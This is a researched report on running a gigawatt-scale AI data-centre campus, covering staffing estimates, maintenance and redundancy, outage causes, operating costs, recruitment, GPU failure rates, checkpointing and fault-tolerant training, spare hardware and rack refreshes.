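The second line assumes that the employer pays each worker for 2,080 hours a year, of which 320 go on leave, sickness and training. Twelve-hour shifts need the same number of people as eight-hour ones, because the total hours to fill are the same.

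The standard campus would fill seven and a half buildings the size of Abilene's, so the table assumes eight. It also assumes that each building has one facility technician and two server technicians on duty at all times, and that two more facility technicians cover the substation and help with jobs that are unsafe to do alone. An operator could replace these assumptions with its own rota.

| Job | Posts around the clock | Day staff | People |
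|---|---|---|---|
| Control room and shift leaders | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Electrical and cooling technicians | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| Server technicians | 16 | 40 | 120 |
| Network technicians | 1 | 15 | 20 |
| Security | 12 | 0 | 60 |
| Stores and deliveries | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| Cleaning and grounds | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Managers, engineers, safety and training | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 44 | 175 | 395 |

A reasonable estimate is therefore about 400 people, with about 220 on site on a weekday and 44 at night. A 350 MW gas plant might add 30 more. The number of server technicians is the least certain, because it depends on how often chips and servers fail. Keeping one extra technician in every building day and night would add 40 people.

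Several different job counts can be accurate for the same campus. If contractors employ the guards, the cleaners and half of the 40 daytime power and cooling technicians, the operator itself employs 285 people, or 29 per 100 MW of facility power. The whole staff, including contractors, comes to 40 people per 100 MW of facility power, or 51 per 100 MW of IT power.

### Why published figures disagree

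Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, estimates that the most automated campuses need 25 to 40 operators per 100 MW. At that rate, the standard campus would have 250 to 400. The article does not name the benchmarks behind this range, and it misapplies the range to its main example, a 250 MW data centre in Jay, Maine. It estimates that the site would need only 25 to 40 people, excluding staff at its solar and hydroelectric plants, but the stated rate gives 63 to 100. The governor's promise of 100 permanent jobs is therefore less inflated than the article suggests.

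Oracle's figures are two to three times higher. Pitcock says an AI data centre typically employs more than a thousand people once it is running. In its September fact sheet, Oracle (2025) promised nearly 1,700 on-site jobs for Abilene and a nearby 600 MW expansion, or about 94 per 100 MW. It promised 1,600 for the 2 GW campus in Shackelford County, or 80 per 100 MW. The Shackelford campus has its own gas plant, but even 100 power-plant workers would account for little of the difference.

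By contrast, the developer of the 1.4 GW Oracle campus in Saline Township, Michigan, based its water forecast on 450 employees, or 32 per 100 MW. Pitcock expects nearly 8,000 operating jobs across Michigan, New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin. The fact sheet lists 4,800 for the Texas and New Mexico sites, which leaves about 3,200 for the other two states. If Michigan had 450 of those, Wisconsin would have about 2,750. Oracle's totals probably include contractors or other workers whom the Michigan forecast left out, but Oracle has not published a breakdown by employer.

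The figures for Abilene show how much depends on what each one covers:

- City documents seen by Bloomberg (2025) required at least 57 full-time jobs with an average wage of $57,600. This was a legal minimum. Crusoe expected more than 100, including turbine operators.
- The city's economic development agency first announced 100 jobs for two buildings and later 400 for eight, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an entry for a state award. The agency's announcement of the larger campus, the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025), gives a minimum of 50 jobs per building.
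- Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* (2026) gives about 300 permanent jobs, with no breakdown.
- An economic forecast, The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025), gives 2,350. This includes power supply and the jobs that spending by the site and its workers would support elsewhere in the area.

| Published | Permanent jobs at Abilene | Jobs per 100 MW | Source |
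|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 57 (minimum) | 5 | Bloomberg |
| February 2025 | 2,350, including indirect jobs | 196 | The Perryman Group |
| May 2025 | 400 | 33 | Development Corporation of Abilene |
| September 2025 | nearly 1,700, with the expansion | 94 | Oracle |
| January 2026 | about 300 | 25 | Construction Owners |

The ratios use 1.2 GW, except for Oracle's, which uses 1.8 GW. The legal minimum may date from when the project was smaller, so its ratio is only a lower bound. Oracle's figure of 1,700 includes the expansion, which went to Microsoft instead. Scaling that figure by power to exclude the expansion gives about 1,130 for Abilene.

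The 300 and 400 are close to the number in the staffing table, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the 400 is just 50 jobs multiplied by eight buildings. A fixed number per building works badly when buildings differ in size. The Real Deal (2026) reports that a campus of 10 to 12 smaller buildings in Guadalupe County, Texas, is expected to have 480 jobs, which is 40 to 48 per building. The two buildings for Microsoft in Abilene will each have 336 MW of IT power, according to Crusoe (2026). At 50 jobs each, they would together have only 100 people for more than six times the IT power of a single Stargate building.

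Staffing also depends on the owner's business. *Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026), by the labour data company Revelio Labs, finds that colocation operators employ more than ten times as many people per square foot as hyperscale operators. Colocation operators have many tenants to serve, and 11 per cent of their employees work in sales and customer support. The staffing ratio is hard to apply to an AI campus, where each square foot uses far more power. The same analysis forecasts 700,000 to 2.5 million on-site jobs from about 700 data centres under construction, or 1,000 to 3,600 per data centre, which is far more than developers promise for even many very large sites.

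Comparing these figures with the construction workforce gives a rough check on them. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, reports that the operating staff may be less than 10 per cent of the construction workforce. For the standard campus, an operating staff of 400 is 6 per cent of the 6,700 construction workers at the peak. Oracle's ratios would give 800 to 940 staff, or 12 to 14 per cent. A fair range for planning is 250 to 850 staff, with 400 in the middle of the better-supported estimates.

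The number of jobs a contract requires matters more to a county than the number announced. Pitcock writes that Oracle expects 1,500 long-term jobs at its New Mexico campus, but that its agreements there require only 775. The agreement should count on-site workers as full-time equivalents and list each employer separately. A headcount would record two half-time workers as two jobs, although together they make one full-time equivalent. Lancium, Crusoe and Oracle could each report part of the same workforce at Abilene, so their numbers may overlap or leave contractors out.

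The count also needs checking every year. Oracle has laid off staff in Abilene, according to employee accounts collected in People Matters' *Oracle cuts jobs at Abilene data centre tied to OpenAI's Stargate project*. Many of the accounts come from Reddit, and Oracle has not commented. The accounts don't give a total for the site or show whether the cuts included the technicians who keep the buildings running.

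### Planned maintenance

Technicians service power and cooling equipment on a schedule because it often shows signs of trouble before it breaks. The next table estimates the yearly maintenance work on the standard campus, assuming it has air-cooled chillers and enough batteries and diesel generators to run the whole site when the grid fails. The quantities and hours are planning assumptions, which the developer should replace with the manufacturers' schedules after choosing the equipment.

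| Equipment | Units | Main work | Hours per unit a year | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 400 | heat scans, oil tests | 4 | 1 |
| Switchgear | 400 | heat scans, cleaning, breaker tests | 16 | 3 |
| Battery systems | 600 | cell checks, fans, discharge tests | 24 | 7 |
| Diesel generators | 330 | test runs, oil, filters, fuel | 40 | 7 |
| Chillers | 500 | coils, fans, compressors, leaks | 72 | 18 |
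| Pumps | 1,000 | bearings, seals, vibration | 8 | 4 |
| Liquid-cooling units | 500 | filters, coolant tests, leaks | 24 | 6 |

The total is 46 person-years, or about 92,000 hours. The 90 facility technicians in the staffing table work about 158,000 hours combined, which leaves roughly 66,000 for patrols, breakdowns and supervising contractors. A campus with as few diesel generators as Abilene would need five or six fewer person-years.

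Chillers need the most work because there are so many of them and they stand outdoors, where dust collects on their coils. Dirty coils make a chiller use more electricity and may leave it unable to provide enough cooling on the hottest afternoons, so the coils have to be cleaned before summer.

Transformers need little attention, but a failure is serious because a replacement can take years to arrive. Gases dissolved in the oil can reveal overheating or sparks inside the tank, so a laboratory test of the oil may give enough warning to plan a repair. A thermal camera finds loose electrical joints in transformers and switchgear. Circuit breakers can sit unused for years and then jam when they need to open. Technicians have to disconnect them to test them properly.

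The battery systems, called uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), carry the load until the generators start. Technicians look for cells that are hotter or have more resistance than their neighbours. They start each generator about once a month and run it under a heavy load once a year, because a diesel engine that only idles collects soot and unburnt fuel. Stored fuel goes bad, so they test and filter it.

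Technicians check the chemistry and flow of the coolant in the liquid-cooling loops. Corrosion or bacteria can block the narrow channels in the metal plates on the chips, and a leaking hose can drip onto live electronics. Outdoor pipes also need protection from frost. Oracle expects each Abilene building to use about 12,625 gallons of water a year for cooling maintenance and water quality, or 101,000 gallons for all eight.

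### Working on equipment without a shutdown

Spare equipment lets technicians do most of this work while the computers run. Engineers call the number of units that a building needs N. An N+1 design has one spare, and a 2N design has two complete sets. In a 2N power system, each rack has two supplies, and either can carry the full load. To service one of them, the technicians:

1. check that the other supply is healthy and has enough capacity
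2. move the load to it
3. switch off the first supply, lock it and test that it is dead
4. do the work, test the equipment and restore the supply

While technicians work on one supply, the building has no spare, so a fault on the other can stop the computers. Managers avoid such work during storms and try not to take both supplies apart in the same week.

An N+1 design costs less but leaves less room for maintenance. Suppose a building has 62 chillers and needs 61. If each is out of service for three days a year, the building has one chiller out on about half of all days. If another chiller fails on one of those days, the building will be short of cooling, at least in hot weather.

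The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and studies data centres, regularly surveys operators. In its latest survey, 44 per cent of respondents most often used 2N for power equipment and 40 per cent most often used N+1 (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*). Donnellan and colleagues expect high equipment prices and limited space to encourage N+1, especially in new buildings with dense racks.

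Some AI developers go further and leave out much of the spare equipment. A training job can restart from its last saved copy, so a short stop delays the work but does not interrupt a service that a hospital or bank relies on. Closing each of the eight buildings for one day of maintenance a year would cost about $18 million, the same as one idle day for the whole campus. If duplicate equipment added 5 per cent to the $9 billion bill for land, buildings and utility works, it would cost $450 million, as much as 25 years of such closures. The main reason to install duplicates is to protect against unplanned failures, which can damage equipment and last much longer.

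### What causes outages

In the 2026 survey, 47 per cent of operators reported an outage with a noticeable effect in the previous three years, down from 74 per cent in 2020. Power was the main cause of the most recent outage in 56 per cent of cases, and no other cause exceeded 13 per cent. Power's share was up from 45 per cent in 2025, but the rise could easily be chance, since there were only 85 answers in 2026 and 96 in 2025.

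Many power outages start in the equipment meant to prevent them. For *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) asked operators to name up to three common causes of their power-related outages. The most common answer was UPS failure (39 per cent), followed by failures of transfer switches, which move the load between supplies (34 per cent), and generators (28 per cent).

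The institute does not count a grid failure as a primary cause, because it assumes a resilient site can power itself. The survey results therefore understate the risk for a campus like Abilene, which cannot run at full load without the grid.

In the outage analysis, 92 per cent of respondents said staff error had played at least a minor part in their significant outages. A technician might, for example, switch off the wrong power supply while the other one is already out of service. The most common error, named by 59 per cent, was failure to follow procedures. Some respondents blamed wrong procedures, too few staff or badly timed maintenance, which are more management's responsibility than the technician's.

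In the main survey, 89 per cent of operators with an outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. Hindsight probably raises that figure, but it was 80 per cent in 2024, so the problem isn't disappearing. Shortages have also led operators to use second-hand equipment and parts from unproven suppliers, which Donnellan and colleagues believe have contributed to several failures.

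These surveys mainly describe ordinary data centres. According to the outage analysis, failures at large AI sites are not yet well understood, and some developers built these sites quickly with little spare equipment. More recent sites seem to have more. In the main survey, 19 per cent of respondents who had a significant outage put its cost above $1 million, whereas a complete stop on the standard campus costs that much in 80 minutes.

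### The yearly bill

Pay varies a great deal. The data centre company behind a building in Bryan, Texas, must employ at least five people with a yearly payroll of $518,000, according to WTAW's *Bryan City Council Approves A Tax Abatement Agreement With The New Owner* (2026). That is $104,000 each, or about $135,000 with an assumed 30 per cent for benefits and other employment costs. The minimum average wage at Abilene comes to $75,000 on the same basis. The estimate for the standard campus uses $120,000, since night work and overtime raise the cost:

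- staff: 400 × $120,000 = $48 million
- parts and specialist services: 2 per cent of $6 billion = $120 million
- electricity: 6.1 million MWh × $60 = $370 million
- computers: $20 billion ÷ 5 years = $4 billion
- buildings and utility works: $9 billion ÷ 20 years = $450 million

The $6 billion is an assumed value for the power and cooling equipment, and the electricity line is based on an assumed average draw of 70 per cent of capacity. The table's electricity range covers draws of 60 to 80 per cent at prices of $50 to $80 per MWh. Replacement parts for the computers are not included.

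| Item | Yearly cost | Plausible range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $48 million | $20–115 million | 1% |
| Power and cooling maintenance | $120 million | $60–180 million | 2% |
| Electricity | $370 million | $260–560 million | 7% |
| Depreciation of computers and network | $4 billion | $3.3–5 billion | 80% |
| Depreciation of buildings and utility works | $450 million | $300–600 million | 9% |
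| Total | $5 billion | $3.9–6.5 billion | |

At $18 million a day, the campus would cost $6.5 billion a year. The working total here is lower mainly because depreciation leaves out the return investors want on their money.

Staffing Microsoft's campus in Abilene would also cost far less than the annual loss in value of its equipment. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) puts the campus's capital cost at $25.5 billion. If computers and networks make up the usual two-thirds or so of that, they will lose about $3.5 billion in value each year, while even a staff of 1,000 would cost only $120 million a year.

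Operators therefore have little to gain from understaffing a site. Doubling the staff of the standard campus would cost another $48 million a year, which is less than the cost of a complete stoppage lasting three days. Finding enough qualified people is a bigger obstacle than the cost.

### Recruitment and competition with utilities

In the 2026 survey, 53 per cent of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46 per cent a year earlier. Twenty-eight per cent had lost staff to competitors and 10 per cent to other industries. Electrical skills were among the scarcest, with 38 per cent of operators reporting a gap, up 13 percentage points from 2023.

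Junior and mid-level operations staff leave most often. In the Uptime Institute's *2025 Data Center Staffing and Recruitment Survey*, 57 per cent of respondents named them among the roles with the highest turnover. Salary spending had risen at 55 per cent of the organisations surveyed. Weinschenk (2025), in *Survey highlights industry staffing crisis*, reports that companies running their own data centres were more than five times as likely as colocation companies to have lost someone with over ten years' service. Many of these long-serving staff are probably retiring, taking with them experience that new technicians need.

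If a fifth of the 400 workers left each year, the campus would have to hire 80 replacements. If each trained for three months, about 20 would be in training at any time. That costs little, but an experienced colleague also has to supervise each trainee. Hiring must begin before a building opens, so that the operating staff can take part in commissioning and learn how the equipment behaves when it fails.

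Local labour markets also differ in size. Abilene's agency counts more than 140,000 workers within reach of the city, so 400 jobs are about 0.3 per cent of that workforce. In a town of 10,000 with perhaps 4,500 workers, the same 400 jobs would be 9 per cent, and most of the skilled staff would have to move there or commute.

Data centres and power companies hire many of the same kinds of workers. Deloitte studied American job advertisements in 39 occupations that both industries rely on, including engineers, technicians, line workers and power-plant operators. Between 2023 and 2025, advertisements for these jobs rose by 64 per cent at data centres and 20 per cent at power companies, compared with 4 per cent across the economy. Data centre advertisements for electrical technicians rose by more than 180 per cent. One vacancy can produce several advertisements, so employment has not necessarily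 grown as fast. Still, a small power company near a new campus could lose the technicians it needs to keep the grid connection working.

Short courses can train people for only some of the posts. Oracle plans a paid 12-week course for data centre technicians in New Mexico in 2027, with no degree or experience required. This may be enough for basic work on servers, but it can't replace an electrician's apprenticeship. In a campus's first years, most of its electricians will have to come from other employers. The crews who wired the buildings are an obvious source, since they already know the equipment and some may want to stop moving between sites. To keep electricians who can earn over $120,000 a year on construction work, the operator would have to offer far more than Abilene's minimum average pay of $57,600.

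## Repairing and replacing the computing hardware

Most server parts run for years without trouble, but a large cluster has so many that one fails every few hours. In ordinary training, a single failure stops every chip in the job. The failure rate determines how much computing the operator loses, how many spare machines it needs and how much work the roughly 120 server technicians on the standard campus have.

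### Why rare faults become constant

A cluster's failure rate is the sum of the failure rates of its parts. If the parts are all alike:

cluster mean time between failures = mean time between failures of one part ÷ number of parts

Suppose that each link between a server and a network switch fails on average once in five years, or 43,800 hours. In a cluster with 100,000 links:

43,800 hours ÷ 100,000 = 0.44 hours, or about 26 minutes

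Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026) cite this example in *MCCL* to show how soon a job on 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure. A cluster of that size would have only a 10 per cent chance of running for an hour without one.

The calculation assumes that links fail independently and at a steady rate. In practice, a power fault or a broken switch can cut off many links at once, and new parts fail more often than parts that have run for a few months. Bursts of failures don't change the average number of repairs, but a job that loses 50 links together stops only once, and spares that cover an average week may run out in a week with many failures.

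Five years is also a pessimistic estimate for a link. At Alibaba, 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and their first switch fail each month, according to figures cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate, 100,000 links would have 57 failures a month, or one every 13 hours. Every server also has GPUs, memory, drives and power supplies that can fail and stop the job.

### Evidence from working clusters

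Meta has published the largest recent record. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Its effective training time was 95 to 97 per cent, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At eight GPUs a server, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours. The causes of the 678 interruptions they recorded were:

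| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| GPU memory | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal connections, including some GPUs | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 6.2% |
| Operating system faults | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 5.6% |
| Wrong numerical results | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 5.3% |
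| Solid-state drives | 4.4% |
| Other | 2.9% |

Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78 per cent of the interruptions to hardware. The clearly hardware-related categories add up to 60 per cent, so the 78 per cent must include many of the timeouts, maintenance stops and wrong results. Cooling caused two of the 678 interruptions.

Meta's rate of unexpected interruptions has fallen by 40 per cent since it trained Llama 3, a model released in 2024. During that training, it had 419 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers. Faulty GPU computation used to be the main cause, but Meta has fixed some faults and now removes malfunctioning GPUs quickly.

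Newer chips may be less reliable at first. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days of language model training on a cluster of 63 servers with 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, from the same Blackwell generation as Abilene's. Lablup, which makes the cluster's management software, collected the measurements with four other companies. They recorded 17 failures, or 4.9 a day per 1,000 servers, about twice Meta's rate. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8. Lablup also counted some slowdowns that did not stop the job, so its rate is not strictly comparable with Meta's.

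The failures were concentrated in a few servers. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a large training job because it had failed or seemed slow. One server had three of the ten GPU failures that Lablup examined in detail.

Delta, a research supercomputer at the University of Illinois, shows the same pattern over a longer period. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) analysed 855 days of its error logs in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. Its 848 Nvidia Ampere GPUs logged 63,253 errors. Most were memory errors of a single type, 99 per cent of which came from one GPU. Servers averaged 67 hours between errors, or 190 hours when the worst GPUs are excluded. Operators can therefore avoid many interruptions by testing new machines hard and removing the bad ones early.

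### Saving progress in checkpoints

Training is a long series of steps, each of which builds on the last. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and of everything else the job needs to continue. After a failure, all the machines go back to the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. Saving often takes time away from training, but saving rarely means repeating more work:

share of time lost = saving time ÷ interval + interval ÷ (2 × mean time between failures)

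The second term has a 2 because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal:

best interval = √(2 × saving time × mean time between failures)

If a save takes one minute and failures are 30 minutes apart, the best interval between saves is √60, or about 8 minutes. The job then spends 13 per cent of its time on saving and 13 per cent on repeating lost work, so it loses about a quarter of its time, not counting restarts. If each restart took 10 minutes, only about 40 per cent would be left for useful training. The rule assumes that failures arrive at random and that a save takes much less time than the gap between failures.

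Small clusters lose far less time. Lablup estimated that saves took 18 to 32 seconds and that jobs ended abnormally once every 56 hours. The best interval between saves in the main phase of training was therefore 45 minutes. The team saved every 134 minutes and lost 2.2 per cent of the time instead of 1.3 per cent. The 23 abnormal endings wasted 22.6 hours of work.

If each save had held up training for a minute, Meta's 32,000-GPU system, with 2.6 hours between interruptions, would have lost 11 per cent of its time to saving and repeating work, even at the best interval between saves. It lost only 3 to 5 per cent in all, so each save can have held up training for no more than about 12 seconds. One way to achieve this is to copy the data quickly into the server's ordinary memory and write it to storage while the GPUs carry on working.

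Restarting a job can take longer than saving a checkpoint. On Lablup's cluster, loading the checkpoint and training data took a median of 31 minutes. Median downtime was 1.9 hours when the software restarted a failed job automatically and 3.3 hours when people did it. One manual recovery took 53 hours, and Lablup attributes the longest waits to nights and weekends. But only 4 of 12 automatic recoveries succeeded, even though each could include many retries. Most of the others met software or network problems that a restart could not fix. In one case, technicians had replaced faulty hardware but nobody had renewed the GPU software licences, so the job had too few usable servers and kept failing for hours.

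### Keeping a job running through a failure

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. Even after much work to speed up restarts, stopping and restarting the whole job took 10 minutes, which would leave 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 per cent, for training. The share spent on new work would be lower still, because after each failure the job has to repeat the work done since its last checkpoint.

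Restarts get slower as clusters grow. Connecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding a replacement GPU could take up to five minutes if the system first returned every machine to the general pool. Meta cut that delay by keeping a few GPUs on standby.

Its new method divides the job into about a dozen groups, each with a full copy of the model. The groups train on different data and combine their results after every step, which takes about 20 seconds. When a GPU fails:

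1. the other groups notice that its group has stopped responding and drop it
2. they redo the interrupted step and continue training
3. the failed group replaces the bad server and restarts
4. it copies the current state of the model from a healthy group and rejoins

Meta tested this once at full scale, with 98,000 GPUs in 12 groups across four buildings. It deliberately stopped one group, and the other 11 continued at full speed per GPU. From this test, Meta calculates that effective training time would be 80 per cent if each failure stalled the whole job for 3 minutes and then left it running on 11 groups for another 7 minutes.

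The benefit depends heavily on how often failures occur. If the failure rate from the 32,000-GPU job also applied to the larger cluster, failures would be 50 minutes apart instead of 18. Lablup cites another estimate of about 30 minutes. The table uses Meta's stall times for all these rates.

| Time between failures | Restarting the whole job | Restarting one group |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
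| 30 minutes | 67% | 88% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 93% |

The 80 per cent figure is a projection, not a measurement from a long run. In the test, dropping the failed group stalled training for about three minutes, and letting it back in added another 100 seconds. At one failure every 18 minutes, these delays would leave effective training time at 72 per cent. The three-minute figure seems to rely on two software fixes that the team had not yet tested at full scale. One concerns a safeguard for the power supply. When 98,000 GPUs stop together, the site's electricity demand falls sharply, so Meta's software slows the drop, which added 45 seconds.

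Dropping a group also leaves some steps with less data, which could harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues tested for this on 256 GPUs with much smaller models and found no lasting difference, even when they removed three groups at once. They did not have the resources to repeat the comparison on the full cluster.

Services that answer users' requests can recover faster than training runs because the model does not change while it runs. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut the recovery time of a service on 80 Huawei chips from 83 seconds to 10 by moving users' requests to the surviving chips and skipping most of the restart.

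### When one failure disables a rack

In older clusters, the fastest connections join the eight GPUs in one server, while in racks like those at Abilene they join 72. Joining more GPUs speeds up training, because they can split each layer of the model between them, but if one fails, the whole group may have to stop.

Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, simulated the effect of GPU failures on a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs. If 0.1 per cent of the GPUs, or about 32, have failed and the job works in groups of 64, the failures are probably spread across about 31 groups. Those groups contain 6 per cent of the cluster, so availability falls to 94 per cent. With groups of eight, the same failures would affect less than 1 per cent of the cluster.

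Arfeen and colleagues found that more than 0.1 per cent of the GPUs would be out of service 81 per cent of the time, assuming the failure rate from Llama 3 and hardware repairs lasting three to five days. The operator would need about 2,500 spare GPUs, or 7.6 per cent, to keep a job with groups of 64 GPUs at full size throughout.

One solution is to let a group with failed GPUs continue with those it has left and give it less work. In simulations this limited the loss of training speed to about 3 per cent, even with many failures. Giving the remaining GPUs extra power cut the loss to below 1 per cent, but the rack would need stronger power and cooling equipment. A simpler option is to use only 64 of a rack's 72 GPUs and keep the other eight (11 per cent) in reserve.

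### Which faults need a technician

Software handles most faults before technicians get involved. In the repair system described in *HardwareDx* (2026), monitoring software takes a suspect server out of service and runs tests that can last many hours. A diagnostic program then identifies the part that is probably faulty. If repeated repair attempts fail, the server is referred to expert technicians. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of cluster reliability, uses a similar sequence in which most servers go through automated repair first and only those still faulty go on to slower manual repair.

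The next table combines the recovery actions listed by Lablup and by Cui and colleagues. Its last column is partly a judgement about what a technician would do next.

| Fault | First response | Work at the rack |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid memory access by a program | restart the job | rarely any |
| Memory error confined to one program | restart the job | replace the GPU if its spare memory runs out |
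| Error on a link between GPUs | reset the GPU | replace a damaged connector or switch |
| GPU's control processor stops responding | reset the GPU or reboot the server | replace the GPU if the fault returns |
| GPU disappears from the server | reboot the server | reseat or replace the GPU |
| Broken network cable | use another route, if there is one | clean or replace the cable |
| Failed drive | remove the server from the job | replace the drive |

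Software can get a job running again without repairing the faulty machine. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures during one large training effort without human help. In those cases, the job may have moved to other servers, leaving the faulty ones for a technician to fix later.

Some faults take up experts' time without producing an obvious alarm. At Meta, seven servers caused 37 interruptions by producing wrong numbers, and tracing the cause took from several hours to several days. Other parts slow down without failing, and the whole job has to wait for them. Lablup's operators noticed slow servers only when they compared the speeds of different runs. One GPU in the same cluster used 254 rows of spare memory in 55 days without a serious error, but then the system stopped detecting it and it had to be replaced. An operator tracking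 its use of spare memory could have replaced it at a convenient time.

### Estimating the repair work

Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which 2 to 5 per cent of servers had a hardware failure each month. Taking 3 per cent for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight to a server:

- repairs: 12,500 servers × 3% = 375 a month, or about 12 a day
- servers out at once: 12.3 a day × 5 days per repair = about 62

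At 2 to 5 per cent, there would be 8 to 21 repairs a day and 41 to 103 servers out of service at once. As a rough check, a cluster of this size would have 29 interruptions a day at Meta's rate, so 12 repairs a day would mean that about four in ten interruptions lead to work at the rack. That is plausible, since resets and restarts clear many faults.

The standard campus has 370,000 chips, so its totals are 3.7 times those for 100,000 chips, or about 46 repairs a day and 230 eight-chip servers out of service at once. Blackwell racks hold servers with fewer chips, but counting the chips in groups of eight keeps the failure rate comparable.

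If each repair takes four hours of technicians' time, including tests and paperwork:

- hours a year: 46 × 365 × 4 = 67,000
- people: 67,000 ÷ 1,760 hours = 38

The four hours per repair is an assumption. The campus would need 13 people if 2 per cent of servers failed and each repair took two hours, or about 125 if 5 per cent failed and each repair took eight. The estimated 120 server technicians would therefore be enough in all but the worst case, with time left for inspections, upgrades and night cover. But failures aren't spread evenly over time, and 38 people would be too few after a power fault that damaged hundreds of servers at once.

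Spare parts cost much more than labour. If 40 per cent of repairs require a new GPU, the campus uses 18 a day, or about 6,700 a year. At $30,000 each, they cost about $200 million a year, compared with less than $5 million for 38 technicians at $120,000 each. The manufacturer may pay for replacements while the warranty lasts. A month's supply is about 550 GPUs, and a stock of 620, costing about $19 million, would allow for ordinary variation. The store also needs cables, drives, power supplies, pumps and coolant hoses. These are much cheaper, but a missing hose can keep a server out of use for as long as a missing GPU can.

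### How many spare machines to keep

With an average of 62 servers out at once, a data centre needs more than 62 spares. If failures are independent, more than 62 servers will be out on almost half of all days, but 80 spares, only 0.6 per cent of the cluster, would cover about 99 per cent of days.

Published allowances for spares are much larger. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs and estimated that it would need 20 per cent spares if recovery takes 40 minutes and 5 per cent if it takes 5 minutes. These figures are hard to reproduce from the simulation's assumed 1 per cent chance of failure per hour. If that is the chance for each GPU, only about five would be recovering at any moment with a 40-minute recovery, far fewer than the 160 spares estimated. Each GPU would also fail every 100 hours on average, whereas Meta's data imply one interruption per GPU every nine and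 a half years. The estimate is useful as a warning about slow recovery on unreliable machines, but it shouldn't be used to set the number of spares for a cluster like Meta's.

Real clusters still keep more than 0.6 per cent spare. Lablup's cluster had 3 spare servers for 60 working ones, or 5 per cent, and sometimes ran short because operators had given the spares other jobs. Google's Ironwood system, which has about 9,000 of the company's own AI chips, can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 16 groups of 64 chips spare, or 11 per cent of the machine, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). Google can swap whole groups because optical switches make each rack independent of the others.

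The size of these groups explains much of the difference. On the standard campus, the 230 faulty servers would be in about 220 of the 5,200 racks. If each fault made its whole rack unusable for a large job, 4 per cent of the racks would be unavailable, even though only 0.5 per cent of the chips were in faulty servers.

Faster swaps would recover most of this capacity. If technicians replaced a faulty server within a day and repaired it later on a bench, only about 46 racks would be affected at once. The operator would need about 230 extra servers, worth roughly $100 million, but would regain the use of about 175 racks, worth nearly $700 million. Spare servers can also earn money by running other jobs until the main job needs them. *AIReSim* models a second pool of servers used this way, with a delay when they switch to the main job. Smaller jobs can also run on the healthy parts of a damaged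 rack.

### How long the hardware lasts

There is little evidence that AI chips wear out within the four to six years over which companies write them off. On Delta, the most serious type of memory error affected only 6 of the 848 Ampere GPUs in two and a half years, mostly during the initial tests. Those GPUs were busy at most about half the time, so chips that train models day and night may age faster. If the standard campus replaces 1.8 per cent of its GPUs (6,700) each year, about 90 per cent of the original GPUs would still be working after six years.

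The usual reason to replace them is that newer chips do more with the same electricity. By Bernstein's estimates, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks would have 2.4 times the computing power of the standard campus with its Blackwell chips. At Bernstein's June prices, the owner could reach that total in two ways:

- replace every rack: $32 billion
- keep the old racks and build another 0.58 GW elsewhere: 0.58 × $47.3 billion = $27 billion

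Building elsewhere is cheaper unless the old hardware sells for more than about $5 billion, a quarter of its original price. But it uses more electricity, which adds around $200 million a year, and the second site needs land, a grid connection and years of work. An owner who can't get more power has a strong reason to replace working computers, while one with room to expand may keep them until they break down too often or cost too much to run.

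### What a refresh involves

Technicians first move the computing work to other halls and erase the stored data. They then drain the coolant, disconnect the racks and wheel them out. If the new racks need the same power and cooling, the rest is much like the original installation. Assuming 200 hours per rack for removal, installation and testing, replacing 5,200 racks takes about 520 person-years.

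Denser racks, such as Vera Rubin or Kyber, also need building work. Electricians must fit heavier cables and switchgear, pipefitters must install larger pipes and pumps, and engineers must check that the floor can carry the weight. If this work took 10 to 20 per cent of the labour needed to build the campus, it would add 800 to 1,600 person-years.

| Refresh completed in one year | Person-years | Peak headcount |
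|---|---|---|
| Similar racks | 520 | 900 |
| Denser racks | 1,300–2,100 | 2,200–3,500 |

The peaks use the same 60 per cent ratio as the construction estimate. With denser racks, a third to a half of the original construction workforce could return to the host town, and many would again need somewhere to stay. A slower programme reduces the peak. The campus has about 30 data halls. If each takes three months and crews work on three at a time, the refresh lasts 30 months, with a tenth of the site closed at any time. Finishing in one year means closing seven or eight halls at once.

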